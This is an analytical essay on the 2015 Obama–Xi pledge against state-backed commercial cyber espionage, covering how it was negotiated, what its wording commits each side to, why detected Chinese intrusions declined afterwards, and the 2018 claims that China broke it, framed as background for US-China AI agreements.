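# The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge against commercial cyber espionage and what it suggests about US-China AI agreements

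## How the 2015 pledge came about and what it says

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither of their governments would hack into companies to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge nominally settled a dispute of several years in which American officials accused China of stealing from American firms and China denied it. Security firms detected fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, and American officials later said that China had broken the pledge. Analysts still dispute both points. The pledge is topical again because in September 2026 the same two governments agreed to open a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It is an earlier case of the two promising restraint in a field where neither can easily see what the other is doing.

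### Two kinds of espionage

Washington's case against China rested on distinguishing espionage by its purpose. The United States accepted traditional espionage, which is spying for political, military or security ends, as "fair game" (Burke 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). American officials considered commercial cyber espionage, which is state-backed hacking that steals business secrets to help companies compete, illegitimate. Either kind can target a private company. A hacker who steals radar designs from a private arms maker for his own country's air force is doing traditional espionage, while one who steals a solar-panel maker's cost figures and gives them to a rival manufacturer is doing commercial espionage.

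Other governments were not obliged to accept this distinction. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, points out that the distinction does not come from international law and that China was not alone in ignoring it. Even the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, treats break-ins at a company and at the Pentagon alike.

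The distinction also fits the American economy better than the Chinese one. An American intelligence agency that stole a foreign firm's secrets would have to choose which American competitor to favour, which is why Harold and colleagues find Washington's claim that it doesn't steal for companies credible. In China the state and the economy are closely intertwined, so it is harder to tell helping a national company from serving the nation. Beijing also defines national security more broadly. Harold and colleagues cite the hacking of the *New York Times* after it reported on the wealth of the family of Wen Jiabao, then prime minister. The party considers damage to its reputation a threat to the regime, so it plausibly saw the hack as a security operation.

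In May 2015, four months before the pledge, the RAND team presented officials, military officers and academics in Beijing with the American argument that commercial cyber espionage is worse than spying for national security. Most did not contest it and a couple seemed to agree, but one senior figure said that spying for national security was worse. When the team asked what China would want in exchange for giving up commercial cyber espionage, almost everyone struggled to name anything. The United States said it did not steal for its companies, so a mutual ban required no concession from it, and China had no other concession in mind. With little to bargain over, the United States was left with pressure as its means of getting a pledge.

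### Two and a half years of pressure

The weak point in the American case had been attribution, or establishing who carried out an intrusion and whether a state directed it. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American firm that investigates break-ins, published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and tied it to more than 100 intrusions in 20 sectors of the American economy, going back to 2006. According to Harold and colleagues, this was the first public argument that intrusions could be traced to the Chinese government and not merely to China. Chinese officials had often replied to complaints by saying they could not police 600 million internet users, but they could hardly say that about their own soldiers.

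The two governments opened a formal Cyber Working Group in 2013, and commercial cyber espionage topped the agenda when Obama met Xi at Sunnylands, in California, that June. Shortly before the meeting, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, flew to Hong Kong and began releasing documents on American hacking abroad, including hacking of targets in China. After that, Washington found it harder to persuade other states that its hacking differed meaningfully from China's.

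With the talks making no progress, American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 in May 2014, the first criminal charges against known state hackers. The 31 counts, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, concerned five companies and a trade union. One officer allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, on its cash flow, production costs and lawyers' advice in a trade case, at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese competitors were selling below fair value. Another allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China, and the emails of executives dealing with a Chinese state-owned company. Prosecutors also alleged that Unit 61398 assigned a third officer to build a "secret" database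 on the steel industry for a state-owned enterprise.

Harold and colleagues noticed that every victim on this list was either a business partner of Chinese firms or their opponent in a trade dispute. They also noticed that very little of the stolen material was intellectual property in the ordinary sense. It was mostly information that would help someone prepare to negotiate with the victim.

In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's immediate response, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the spokesman Qin Gang denied that the Chinese government or military had ever taken part in cyber theft of trade secrets, but he did not defend the practice. He accused the United States of hacking Chinese ministries, companies and universities on a large scale, and announced that China was suspending the working group. He also applied the term "cyber theft"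 to American intelligence-gathering, rejecting the distinction the United States drew between that and commercial espionage.

The indictment also had a practical weakness, because the five officers were unlikely ever to appear in an American court. *Executive Order 13694* (2015), which Obama signed on 1 April, allowed the Treasury to freeze the American property of foreign hackers who posed a significant threat to the country's security or economy. It also covered foreign companies that received or used trade secrets they knew had been stolen through hacking. A Chinese company with American bank accounts and customers had more to lose from these sanctions than an army officer did.

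That summer Americans learned that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps the federal government's staff records, and taken the data of some 22 million people. Officials privately blamed China. The breach badly soured the mood before Xi's visit, but it would not have violated the pledge. The hackers took a government's files on its own employees, probably to recruit or blackmail them, and no company stood to gain a competitive advantage. American officials acknowledged this. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* quotes James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, as saying that he "kind of salutes them for what they did". Harold and colleagues argue that if Washington wanted a rule against commercial cyber espionage only, it had to grant that the personnel breach was no less legitimate than its own spying.

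At the end of August, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing "unprecedented" sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals who profited from stolen secrets (relayed in Beattie, 2015, *US Preparing Sanctions Over Alleged Chinese Cybertheft*). But officials quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Eyes China, Russia Sanctions Over Cyber Attacks* (2015) said that nobody had made a final decision and that acting before Xi's trip was possible but unlikely.

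The threat of sanctions was enough to bring a senior Chinese delegation to Washington. Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party commission for political and legal affairs, led it in four days of talks, according to DW's *US, China conclude cybersecurity talks* (2015). He met the secretary of homeland security, the director of the FBI and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. On 16 September, Hackett reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (2015) that the sanctions would not come before the visit. The same day, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The *Washington Post* reported that China had arrested some hackers before the summit. Washington had not confirmed the arrests when Segal wrote, and outside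 experts suggested that the men had supplied malicious software to the PLA but did not belong to it.

Many American observers concluded that the threat of sanctions had produced the pledge. "Meng's visit shows the Chinese are desperate to avoid cybersanctions," the China scholar Scott Kennedy said in The Daily Beast's *Obama Won't Sanction China for Cyber Spying*. The timing supports him, but it is most of the evidence. Harold and colleagues, who were surprised by the agreement, treat the avoidance of sanctions as one possible interpretation. Their interviews in Beijing suggest that China also wanted something to announce at the summit, as proof that the two countries could get along, and cared less about the particular content. They also heard that China might return to talks without losing face over the indictment if there were a new forum under a different name, which the two governments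 then created.

### The text, phrase by phrase

The pledge is one sentence in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), a list of summit outcomes that also covers ivory, ocean conservation and tourism. The English version of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same sentence under item 48. Nearly three weeks later, Conventus Law (2015) observed that neither government had released anything more detailed.

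The sentence opens with the promise that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". This promise applies only to the governments, so it does not cover private criminals. In the transcript published by The American Presidency Project as *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, which Obama found fair.

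"Conduct or knowingly support" covers both hacking by a state's own services and state support for outside hackers. The word "knowingly" means a government can claim it didn't know what a contractor did. "Cyber-enabled" limits the promise to hacking, so bribing an engineer to walk out with blueprints would not breach it. Another clause in the Chinese list, item 11(6), is not limited to hacking, but in it the two countries only affirm that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property to benefit their companies.

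The drafters extended "intellectual property" to include "trade secrets or other confidential business information". Without those words, the pledge might not have covered most of what the five PLA officers allegedly took (emails, cost data, legal strategy).

The last phrase expresses the American distinction by limiting the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Whether a theft breaks the promise therefore depends on its purpose, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to establish about an intrusion, and the same stolen file can serve both an air force and an aircraft maker. As Burke notes, neither leader said what he thought the clause covered, and this omission contributed to later disputes over it.

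Burke also counts this as the first time that any Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction. That is true of the published text, but Xi said through an interpreter that both governments would refrain from "online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning commercial purpose as Obama did.

The other cyber commitments are longer than the pledge and deal mainly with police work. Each government agreed to answer promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity, to cooperate in investigating it as far as national law allowed, and to report back. A ministerial dialogue would meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that to review how quickly and how well each side was answering. The two governments would use a hotline to escalate problems with those requests, a narrower purpose than that of a crisis line between leaders. A group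 of senior experts would discuss norms of state behaviour in cyberspace.

The Chinese participants in the dialogue were to include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service. The PLA, whose officers were accused of the hacking, was not listed.

The pledge was a political commitment with no provision for verifying that the other side kept its word, and neither side gained a right to inspect anything. The two presidents named no one to decide whether an intrusion broke the promise, and they set no penalty for breaking it. Loretta Lynch, the US attorney general, and Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, presented the ministerial dialogue as "a means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld" (Lynch and Johnson, in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*). But under the agreed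 text, the dialogue was to review answers to requests, and a police ministry could answer every request on time while another agency kept stealing.

Enforcement was still left to the United States. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" Obama said in the Rose Garden. He had told Xi that he would use sanctions and any other tools against hackers, for past as well as future conduct.

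### What the two governments built on it

Similar commitments soon followed. Britain reached an agreement like it with China, and Segal mentions a report that Germany would sign one in 2016. In November 2015, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, affirmed in Antalya, Turkey, that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for competitive advantage (ICT is information and communications technology). Burke doubts that they would have gone so far without the American–Chinese text, which they copied almost word for word. They weakened the commitment by changing "will" to "should", but they also removed a possible excuse by dropping "knowingly".

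The arrangements for cooperation took longer to set up. At the first ministerial dialogue, in Washington on 1 December 2015, the two sides adopted guidelines on what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should reply, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They also planned a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined incident. The hotline did not yet exist, and the ministers gave themselves until the next meeting to decide what it was for and how it would work. *Consensus reached on cybercrime* (Chen, 2015) described it as linking officials up to the rank of minister.

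That meeting took place in Beijing in June 2016. Lynch and Johnson stayed home to deal with the Orlando shooting investigation, as The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reported, and Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, led the American side. The delegations agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures and decided to test it before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). Progress on everyday contact was more modest, with permanent email addresses still to come. "We are very pleased to have temporary email addresses," Spaulding said in Reuters' *U.S. sees progress in latest cyber talks with China* (2016).

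Some people mocked the almost nine months it took to set up an email channel, but the channel did get used, if the Chinese account is right. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) recounts unofficial talks in Beijing in January 2017, where Chinese participants said the channel had handled more than 2,000 incidents. They said most involved botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit websites and security holes in genuine ones, which are problems that both countries' authorities want to solve. The participants did not list theft of trade secrets by a state among the categories.

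By the third dialogue, on 7 December 2016, the hotline had opened, more than a year after the presidents promised it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), the ministers repeated the pledge and recommended continuing to meet "each year". The 2015 text had required two meetings a year.

The arrangement briefly outlived Obama's presidency. In April 2017, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up four new dialogues, and one of them, on law enforcement and cybersecurity, replaced the 2015 forum. It met on 4 October 2017. The agenda now included deportations, narcotics and fugitives as well as cyber issues, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* restates the pledge in full, and both sides declared that their earlier cyber agreements remained valid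 and that they would keep the hotline. The PLA was still not part of the formal process, and the American military wanted more chances to talk to it about cyberspace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*. The ministers said they hoped to make enough progress to justify another round in 2018, but that round appears never to have taken place.

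## Why detected Chinese intrusions fell

The first detailed evidence on whether Chinese hackers had changed their behaviour came in June 2016 from FireEye, a security company that by then owned Mandiant, the firm that had exposed Unit 61398. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 network compromises since early 2013, defined as successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 hit American organisations and 80 hit organisations in 25 other countries. The number under way in a given month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to under 10 by May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

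### What one company could count

FireEye could see the client networks it monitored, the break-ins Mandiant investigated, and threat data from its own products. The company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries, according to Weedon's (2015) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. But its customers were not a random sample of China's targets. Oren Falkowitz, a former National Security Agency analyst who ran a rival firm, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* that any claim of a rise or fall rested on "a small sample size".

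The count also doesn't isolate the commercial espionage that the pledge prohibits. A *Washington Post* article reposted by China Watch Canada (2016) noted that the analysts did not separate commercial from political espionage, or military hackers from intelligence agency hackers.

The monthly figures are for active compromises, so a hacker who stayed in a network for six months evidently counted six times. At 60 new break-ins a month, FireEye would have passed its total of 262 within five months. The monthly count can fall because hackers break in less often or because victims find them sooner, and victims were finding them much sooner in these years. Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery fell from 229 days in 2013 to 205 in 2014 (eWeek, *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds*, 2015), 146 in 2015 (SecurityWeek) and 99 in 2016 (SC Media, *Cybercriminal's skills now on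 par with nation states*).

The number of active compromises is roughly the number of new ones per month multiplied by the months each one lasts. If Chinese groups had kept breaking in at the 2013 rate while their stays shortened in line with those medians, the count would have dropped from 60 to about 26 by 2016 (60 × 99/229). This is a rough estimate because the medians cover intruders of every nationality, but it suggests that quicker discovery could explain much of the fall without any change of policy in Beijing. New break-ins must also have dropped by something like 80 percent to bring the count from 26 down to a handful.

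The counts for the last few months were also provisional. emptywheel's *Cyber-Goggles* (2016), a sceptical blog post, pointed out that the numbers might rise once companies called in FireEye over hacks that had begun months or years earlier. The median time to discovery was about 100 days, so roughly half of the break-ins from late February 2016 would still have been unknown in early June. But FireEye still put the level at a handful in early 2017, so late discoveries do not seem to have erased the decline.

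FireEye had no obvious commercial reason to play down a threat it sold protection against. But it may have welcomed an outside explanation for its financial troubles. According to *What FireEye's Stock Crash Says About Hacking* (Wieczner, 2016), it had already blamed the truce with Obama for weak results in 2015, and its shares fell by as much as 17 percent on one day in August 2016 after it missed its earnings targets. American intelligence agencies, which had their own sources, also saw a decline. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) cites National Security Agency director Michael Rogers and CIA head John Brennan.

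### How much of the fall came before the pledge

A FireEye author writing in The Cipher Brief in early 2017 reported more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the pledge, and "a relative handful" since. If we treat these figures as 60, 30, 24 and 5, operations fell by 55 in total, and 36 of that drop, or about 65 percent, came before the pledge. More than half of the drop came by early 2015, before Obama signed the sanctions order.

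FireEye's monthly chart puts a higher share of the decline before the pledge. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimates from the chart that there were 35 intrusions in December 2014, 15 in August 2015, 10 in September and 3 in May 2016. From a starting count of 60, the total fall was 57, of which 50, or 88 percent, came before the pledge. The two results differ mainly because the count dropped steeply over the summer of 2015. The "two dozen" probably describes the level before that drop and the 10 the level after it.

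How much credit the pledge deserves therefore depends partly on that summer's drop in intrusions. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) called the drop the most dramatic part of the decline. A few days before the summit, Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, already said that the pace of new breaches "feels like it's tempering" (quoted in Reuters' *Chinese computer hackers hit pause ahead of Obama summit* (2015)). FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged the lull to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. But the hackers mostly didn't come back in October, after the visit, which is the best evidence that the pledge itself had an effect. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, the pledge "locked in a trend".

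Chua goes further and argues that the pledge accelerated the decline. The count fell by 57 percent in the nine months to August 2015 and by 70 percent in the nine months from September. But the second figure is a drop from 10 to 3, and two more compromises in May 2016 would have made it 50 percent, a smaller fall than before the pledge. In absolute terms, the count did fall more slowly after the pledge (by 7, against 20 before). Chua also found that the count varied much less from month to month after September 2015, and took this as a sign of control from above. Some of that steadiness is to be expected, because counts close to zero tend to vary less.

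The other sources in the thesis are mixed. Two more security firms saw Chinese activity decline. Symantec reported in 2017 that detections of Chinese espionage malware had "dropped considerably" after the pledge. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, had reported continuing intrusions in October 2015, but its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch later called the change "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years". Broader counts of attacks did not fall steadily. Verizon's figures, which Chua does not break down by country, fell from 548 in 2014 to 247 in 2015 and then rose to 328. Hackmageddon, a public log of attacks worldwide, recorded an average of 73 a month in 2014, 85 in 2015 and 89 in 2016. Chua suggests that Chinese restraint may have slowed the growth in attacks, but this assumes that hackers in every other country behaved as before, and the log does not separate out Chinese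 attacks.

Several observers saw a real decline in detected intrusions, and most of it came before the pledge. The four main explanations imply different things about when the decline should have come, which targets it should have spared and whether the hackers should have changed their methods.

### Pressure from Washington

Members of the Obama administration believed they had caused the decline. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general for national security, said the lesson for governments that identify cyber thieves was "don't fear making it public" (quoted in Sanger, 2016, *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*). On this view, the indictment and the threat of sanctions made commercial theft riskier, and Beijing had already decided to cut back when it made the pledge. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that the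 Chinese could accept the agreement "because they had already changed direction".

The most specific evidence is a November 2015 *Washington Post* report based on accounts from current and former American officials. The report, quoted in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb* (Wittes, 2015), said that the PLA "quietly began dismantling its economic espionage apparatus" in the months after the indictment. It said PLA leaders, with Xi's approval, reviewed the army's hacking and tried to halt collection that was not central to national security. Wittes, a legal scholar who had earlier wondered whether the indictment was just clever publicity, was largely persuaded, although the officials were describing the success of their own government's policy.

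If pressure caused the decline, the count should have dropped after the indictment in May 2014 and again after news of the sanctions threat in August 2015. Commercial theft from American companies should have dropped most, and the hackers would have had no particular reason to change their tools. The first date fits well. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions for April 2014, the month before the indictment, and the decline started within weeks. The second fits less well, because the count was already dropping in July. News of possible sanctions can explain why it kept falling, but not the first half of the decline, which was over before the sanctions order existed.

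The evidence on targets also favours this explanation, since hackers who feared American punishment would have moved to targets elsewhere. John Hultquist, a FireEye manager, said in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* that economic espionage had become rare in the West but continued "unabated" in Asia. One group that had breached many American victims up to 2014 stopped doing so and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used hijacked American servers. Segal writes in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the security firm Kaspersky reported a nearly threefold rise in Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries in the first seven months of 2016. But FireEye also described a combined decline across the United States and 25 other countries, and it gave no monthly figures for each country, so it isn't possible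 to check whether American victims benefited most.

The weak point in this explanation is how the charges would have changed China's behavior, since the five officers were never likely to stand trial. Wittes admitted that he was "honestly not sure" why the charges bothered Chinese officials so much. Perhaps the charges revealed to Xi something unwelcome about his own army.

### Xi's hold on the army

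The second explanation is that PLA hackers did much of the commercial hacking as a sideline, not as Beijing's policy. They used the army's training and equipment to steal for companies that paid them, and Xi had his own reasons for wanting it stopped. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". He thought the loss from stopping was small for China as a whole but huge for individual companies and army units.

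The PLA had been in business before. It once had interests in an estimated 20,000 businesses, from drug companies to brothels, and in 1998 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, ordered it to give up most of them. The indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build its database, which hints at private trade. Some of the groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones, which no government programme to help Chinese industry would have ordered. Greg Austin, an expert on Chinese cyber policy, observed that some 400 Chinese firms could have used the files taken from SolarWorld. It is hard to see how a central programme would have chosen which firms got them, but hackers working for a paying customer would not have had to choose.

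Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, reasoned that if this were true, outsiders would see military hacking decline gradually as new rules reached the lower ranks and nervous junior officers referred decisions to their superiors. Purely commercial targets would benefit most, while companies with militarily useful technology might face more focused attacks.

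The incidents FireEye listed after the pledge largely fit this pattern. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. They targeted an American contractor's work on military projects, navigation software, and a European consultancy's files on technology used by the American military. They also entered four semiconductor firms, where FireEye saw no theft of data. FireEye also listed a health care provider and a media company, but personal records and journalists' files are ordinary targets for a spy service.

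Neither Xi's anti-corruption campaign nor the reorganisation of the PLA fits the timing of the fall well. Xi announced the campaign in January 2013, but the number of detected intrusions stayed high for more than a year afterwards. The major reorganisation, which put the PLA's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline, so it can't have caused the fall, though it may have helped to make it last. To explain the fall in mid-2014, there would have to have been a crackdown on the hackers themselves before the reorganisation. The main evidence for one is the same *Washington Post* report, which mentions a crackdown on hackers who were moonlighting, in the months after the indictment.

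Central control should also have made the groups change together, but FireEye found no coordinated shift in how they worked. FireEye doubted, however, that the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree, which makes this weaker evidence against the theory. The groups included contractors, patriotic volunteers and even criminals.

### Exposure and new tools

Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 in February 2013 prompted a series of others, each publishing a Chinese group's tools and internet addresses so that defenders could block them. Detected intrusions may have fallen because the hackers had to stop and replace what had been exposed. FireEye describes one group that used the same set of tools from 2009 until late 2014, when a report exposed one of its preferred tools. The group then replaced many of them, in some cases with versions designed to evade detection.

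The record suggests that public exposure was not the main cause of the decline. If it had been, each exposed group's intrusions would have dipped, then recovered once the group had new tools, and its targets would have stayed the same. But the biggest exposure, in February 2013, was followed by a peak of just over 70 active compromises that September, according to MIT Technology Review. The later decline lasted for years. One of the groups FireEye tracked kept its tools and infrastructure unchanged from mid-2014 to June 2016 and went on breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States.

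Exposure mattered more for its political effect. Mandia cited the embarrassment that his firm's report had caused, and prosecutors charged officers of the unit that the report had named. Sanger reported that by 2016 the unit had largely stopped operating and its hackers had been dispersed to other military, private and intelligence units.

### Stealth and the move to the MSS

The least comforting explanation, which starts from that dispersal, is that detection fell more than theft did. Segal wrote of FireEye's figures that "absence of evidence is not the same thing as evidence of absence." Chinese hackers had been easy to catch. Several groups would break into the same company without knowing of each other, and members of Unit 61398 logged in to their personal Facebook accounts through the army's hacking network. Austin thinks that they moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, which took everything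 and sorted it later, to stealing chosen files. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, imagined the order from above as "Guys, cool the hot-rodding," meaning that they should steal what was worth stealing, but less obviously.

If detections fell because the hackers had become stealthier, their methods should have improved. Chua looked at two groups that security firms had tracked for years. APT3 was using the same remote-control program in 2016 as before and had no new exploits for unknown software flaws. APT10 had built some new tools but also relied on one that anyone could download. Chua also scored the severity of sixteen attacks attributed to China and found a slight decline, whereas a shift to fewer but better thefts should have produced a rise. He assigned the scores himself and called them fairly subjective. Both tests can only include hackers who got caught, so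 they would miss a group that had become really good at hiding.

FireEye called the remaining threat "more focused, calculated" but saw no general change in methods. Both can be true if the less skilled groups stopped, which would have raised the average skill of those still active even if none of them improved. According to FCW, the company had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, compared with 13 that broke into Western and Japanese companies after the pledge.

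The other version of this explanation, which Mattis considered the worst case, is that Beijing moved the work from the PLA to the MSS. In this version, Beijing still wanted commercial secrets, but security firms had traced the PLA's hacking to individual officers, so Beijing chose the MSS, which had better tradecraft and could use contractors it could disown. The pledge would then have been hollow from the start. If this theory is right, the PLA's groups should go quiet while the MSS's groups become busier, still target commercial companies, and take more care to hide. The number of detected intrusions would fall only because the MSS was harder to catch.

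Parts of this explanation are well supported, including the shift of hacking from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The *Washington Post* report that credited the indictment with changing the PLA also said that the MSS was still conducting "significant commercial espionage operations". American intelligence officials told Sanger in 2016 that much of the hacking had shifted to the intelligence agencies, which could more easily claim to be stealing national security secrets. *China's spies for hire*, a 2021 *New York Times* article by Mozur and Buckley, said that Xi had transferred responsibility for hacking to the MSS after sloppy attacks and the military reorganisation. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said that the MSS was by then conducting most of China's cyber espionage worldwide, while the Strategic Support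 Force prepared for wartime attacks on military targets and infrastructure.

None of this shows that the MSS took over the PLA's commercial thefts at their former volume. The MSS was already hacking before the pledge (it was probably behind the breach at the Office of Personnel Management), so its share of Chinese intrusions would have grown if the PLA had withdrawn, even if the MSS had done nothing new. FireEye's data can't show whether the MSS took over the thefts, because its analysts did not sort the intrusions by agency.

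### Which explanations can be true together

Mattis warned that the causes might work "in complementary ways that are difficult to separate from one another", and the timing supports this. Xi had wanted a more disciplined army since he took power, but the decline began only after the indictment, which exposure had made possible. The PLA probably cut back when it did because of American pressure. Xi's own aims probably also explain how far the cutback went and why it lasted. The pledge then gave Xi a further reason to rein in freelancers, as Harold and colleagues had also suggested.

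All of this is compatible with a move to the MSS. Leaders who were embarrassed by their soldiers and determined to control them could well have given the most valuable work to the MSS because they trusted it more. American pressure would then have changed who did the hacking and how much of it was visible, and perhaps also how much companies lost.

The fall in FireEye's count is consistent with Beijing giving up commercial cyber espionage, with its stealing as much as before through better hackers, and with many possibilities in between. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about what the MSS and its contractors took from companies after September 2015, and for whom.

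## Whether China broke the pledge

In March 2018, two and a half years after the pledge, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to take their trade secrets. It had been investigating Chinese technology policy under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs. By December, a senior National Security Agency official and the deputy attorney general had also said that China was not keeping the pledge. Their evidence varied considerably in quality.

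### The accusations of 2018

Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, noted that the Trade Representative's Section 301 report cited only one specific example of hacking from the years after 2015, a criminal case of November 2017. Prosecutors had charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment. The theft from Trimble allegedly took place between December 2015 and March 2016, after the pledge, and concerned a commercial product, which is consistent with a breach. Private researchers had already identified Boyusec as a contractor for the MSS, but the charges did not mention this or accuse the Chinese state of anything.

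In September 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published a study of the United States, Germany and Australia, all of which had received such promises from China. It found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" in all three cases. According to Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, the study drew on public reporting and on interviews with officials and security companies. The public evidence, which the institute summarised in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), does not fully support the finding. For the United States, it is the Trade Representative's own conclusion. For Germany, it is an industry association's estimate, not limited to Chinese hackers, that cyber espionage affected 53 percent of companies and cost €55 billion a year. For Australia, it is a theft that predates the country's agreement with China, an intrusion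 at a university, and annual security service reports that do not name China.

Rob Joyce, who had run the National Security Agency's hacking division and then cyber policy at the White House, had better sources. Asked on a panel in November 2018 whether China was violating the agreement, he answered "We think they are," according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* The Washington Times (2018) quoted him as saying that Chinese behaviour had eroded "in the last year", which dates the resurgence to about the end of 2017. On the same panel, Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike said his firm had seen Chinese attacks drop by more than 90 percent in the months after the deal and then come back, against law firms, insurers, manufacturers and biotechnology companies. Neither man is reported to have said what the hackers took or who received it. The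 list of targets doesn't show whether the spying was commercial, since a law firm might hold a client's merger plans but might also represent a dissident or an arms maker.

Some of the other accusations that autumn concerned theft without hacking, which the pledge doesn't cover. When Jeff Sessions, the attorney general, announced charges against Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, he said that Chinese economic espionage was "increasing rapidly". The alleged thieves were employees who had changed jobs. A judge acquitted the company in 2024.

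The most detailed hacking case came on 20 December 2018, when prosecutors charged two members of APT10, one of the groups whose tools Chua had examined. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the MSS. From about 2014 into 2018, the group allegedly broke into managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems, and then into the networks of the providers' clients in at least 12 countries. The victims included a mining company, a drilling company, a car-parts supplier and a global financial institution. Because one break-in at a provider could give access to many clients' networks, losses could grow even while the number of intrusions stayed low.

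Of the public evidence from 2018, the APT10 case comes closest to showing that China broke the pledge. In the US Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* (2018), Rosenstein said that the group's hacking "violates the commitment" China had made. He inferred a commercial purpose from the choice of victims, many of which worked in sectors promoted by Beijing's industrial plan, Made in China 2025. But the plan covers ten broad industries, several of which also matter to military planners, and Rosenstein named no Chinese company that had received stolen information. APT10 had also stolen from NASA laboratories and taken the personal data of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which is traditional espionage. Still, it is hard to think of a military reason for breaking into a mining company, unless the hackers entered some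 clients' networks just because they could.

### Reasons to think it was holding

In July 2018 James Lewis, who had attributed Chinese restraint to Xi's plans for the army, told Mitchell that "most people think [the 2015 deal] is holding". Christopher Painter, the State Department's former top cyber official, said it was "not clear" from the Section 301 report that China had violated the agreement. He said the Boyusec case would worry him only if the administration could show that the state itself had acted, and not people merely "associated" with it. Painter had his own record to defend, and the administration had a reason to find violations because it wanted tariffs. But its State Department also declined to name a violation, telling Mitchell that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence.

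The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly violated the pledge's terms. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) treats this less as a sign of good faith than of Chinese hackers having learned to use the leeway in the wording.

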